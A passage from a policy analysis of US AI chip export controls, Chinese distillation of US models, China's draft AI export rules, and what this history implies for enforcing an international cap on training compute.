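BIS issued all five rules that widened the controls between October 2022 and November 2026 as "interim final" rules, which an agency can put into force before dealing with public comments. BIS can therefore respond quickly to a new chip or a new route, but it can also extend the controls without much debate. A later administration can undo these rules almost as easily, as the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal showed. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could block the repeal of a restriction.

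### Distillation and China's own controls

The dispute has now spread from chips to the use of model outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model but not to the chips used to train it.

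Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that, according to one American official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. If the government restricted it, companies would have to check who their users are and look for suspicious patterns in their queries, so the controls would affect people who have never bought or rented an AI chip.

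China is also developing export controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

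China's list was still a draft in early December 2026. Until the final version takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft does not cover remote use, whereas the United States has just restricted remote access to chips. A developer that works in both countries may now need permission from two governments that are each trying to limit the other.

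### Slowing a rival and stopping everyone

The American controls can succeed even if many chips get through, because each chip China doesn't get may still slow it down. A ban on dangerous AI has to be much stricter. Suppose smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in a year, each as fast as an H100. Running at half speed, 1% of them would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days.

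The scale of chip smuggling since 2022 may exaggerate how hard it would be to enforce a treaty. The United States has had to work against the Chinese government, which has no reason to help it find smuggled chips. If China joined a treaty, it would inspect its own data centres and watch its own borders.

BIS kept the main performance threshold at 4,800 and added new limits because companies redesigned chips, bought them through subsidiaries, rented them or learned to make their own. It wasn't responding to better algorithms, which let people do more with less computing and would make a training cap tighten every year. The history therefore offers little evidence about that problem. A worldwide cap would have to deal with better algorithms as well as everything companies did in response to the export controls.

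The retreats from export controls are an even weaker guide to how a total ban would go. American companies could keep building AI under the export controls, and the officials who allowed H200 sales thought they were giving up part of a lead in return for money and better relations with China. A government that believed one more large training run might kill everyone would have much less reason to accept that bargain or to let its controls lapse.
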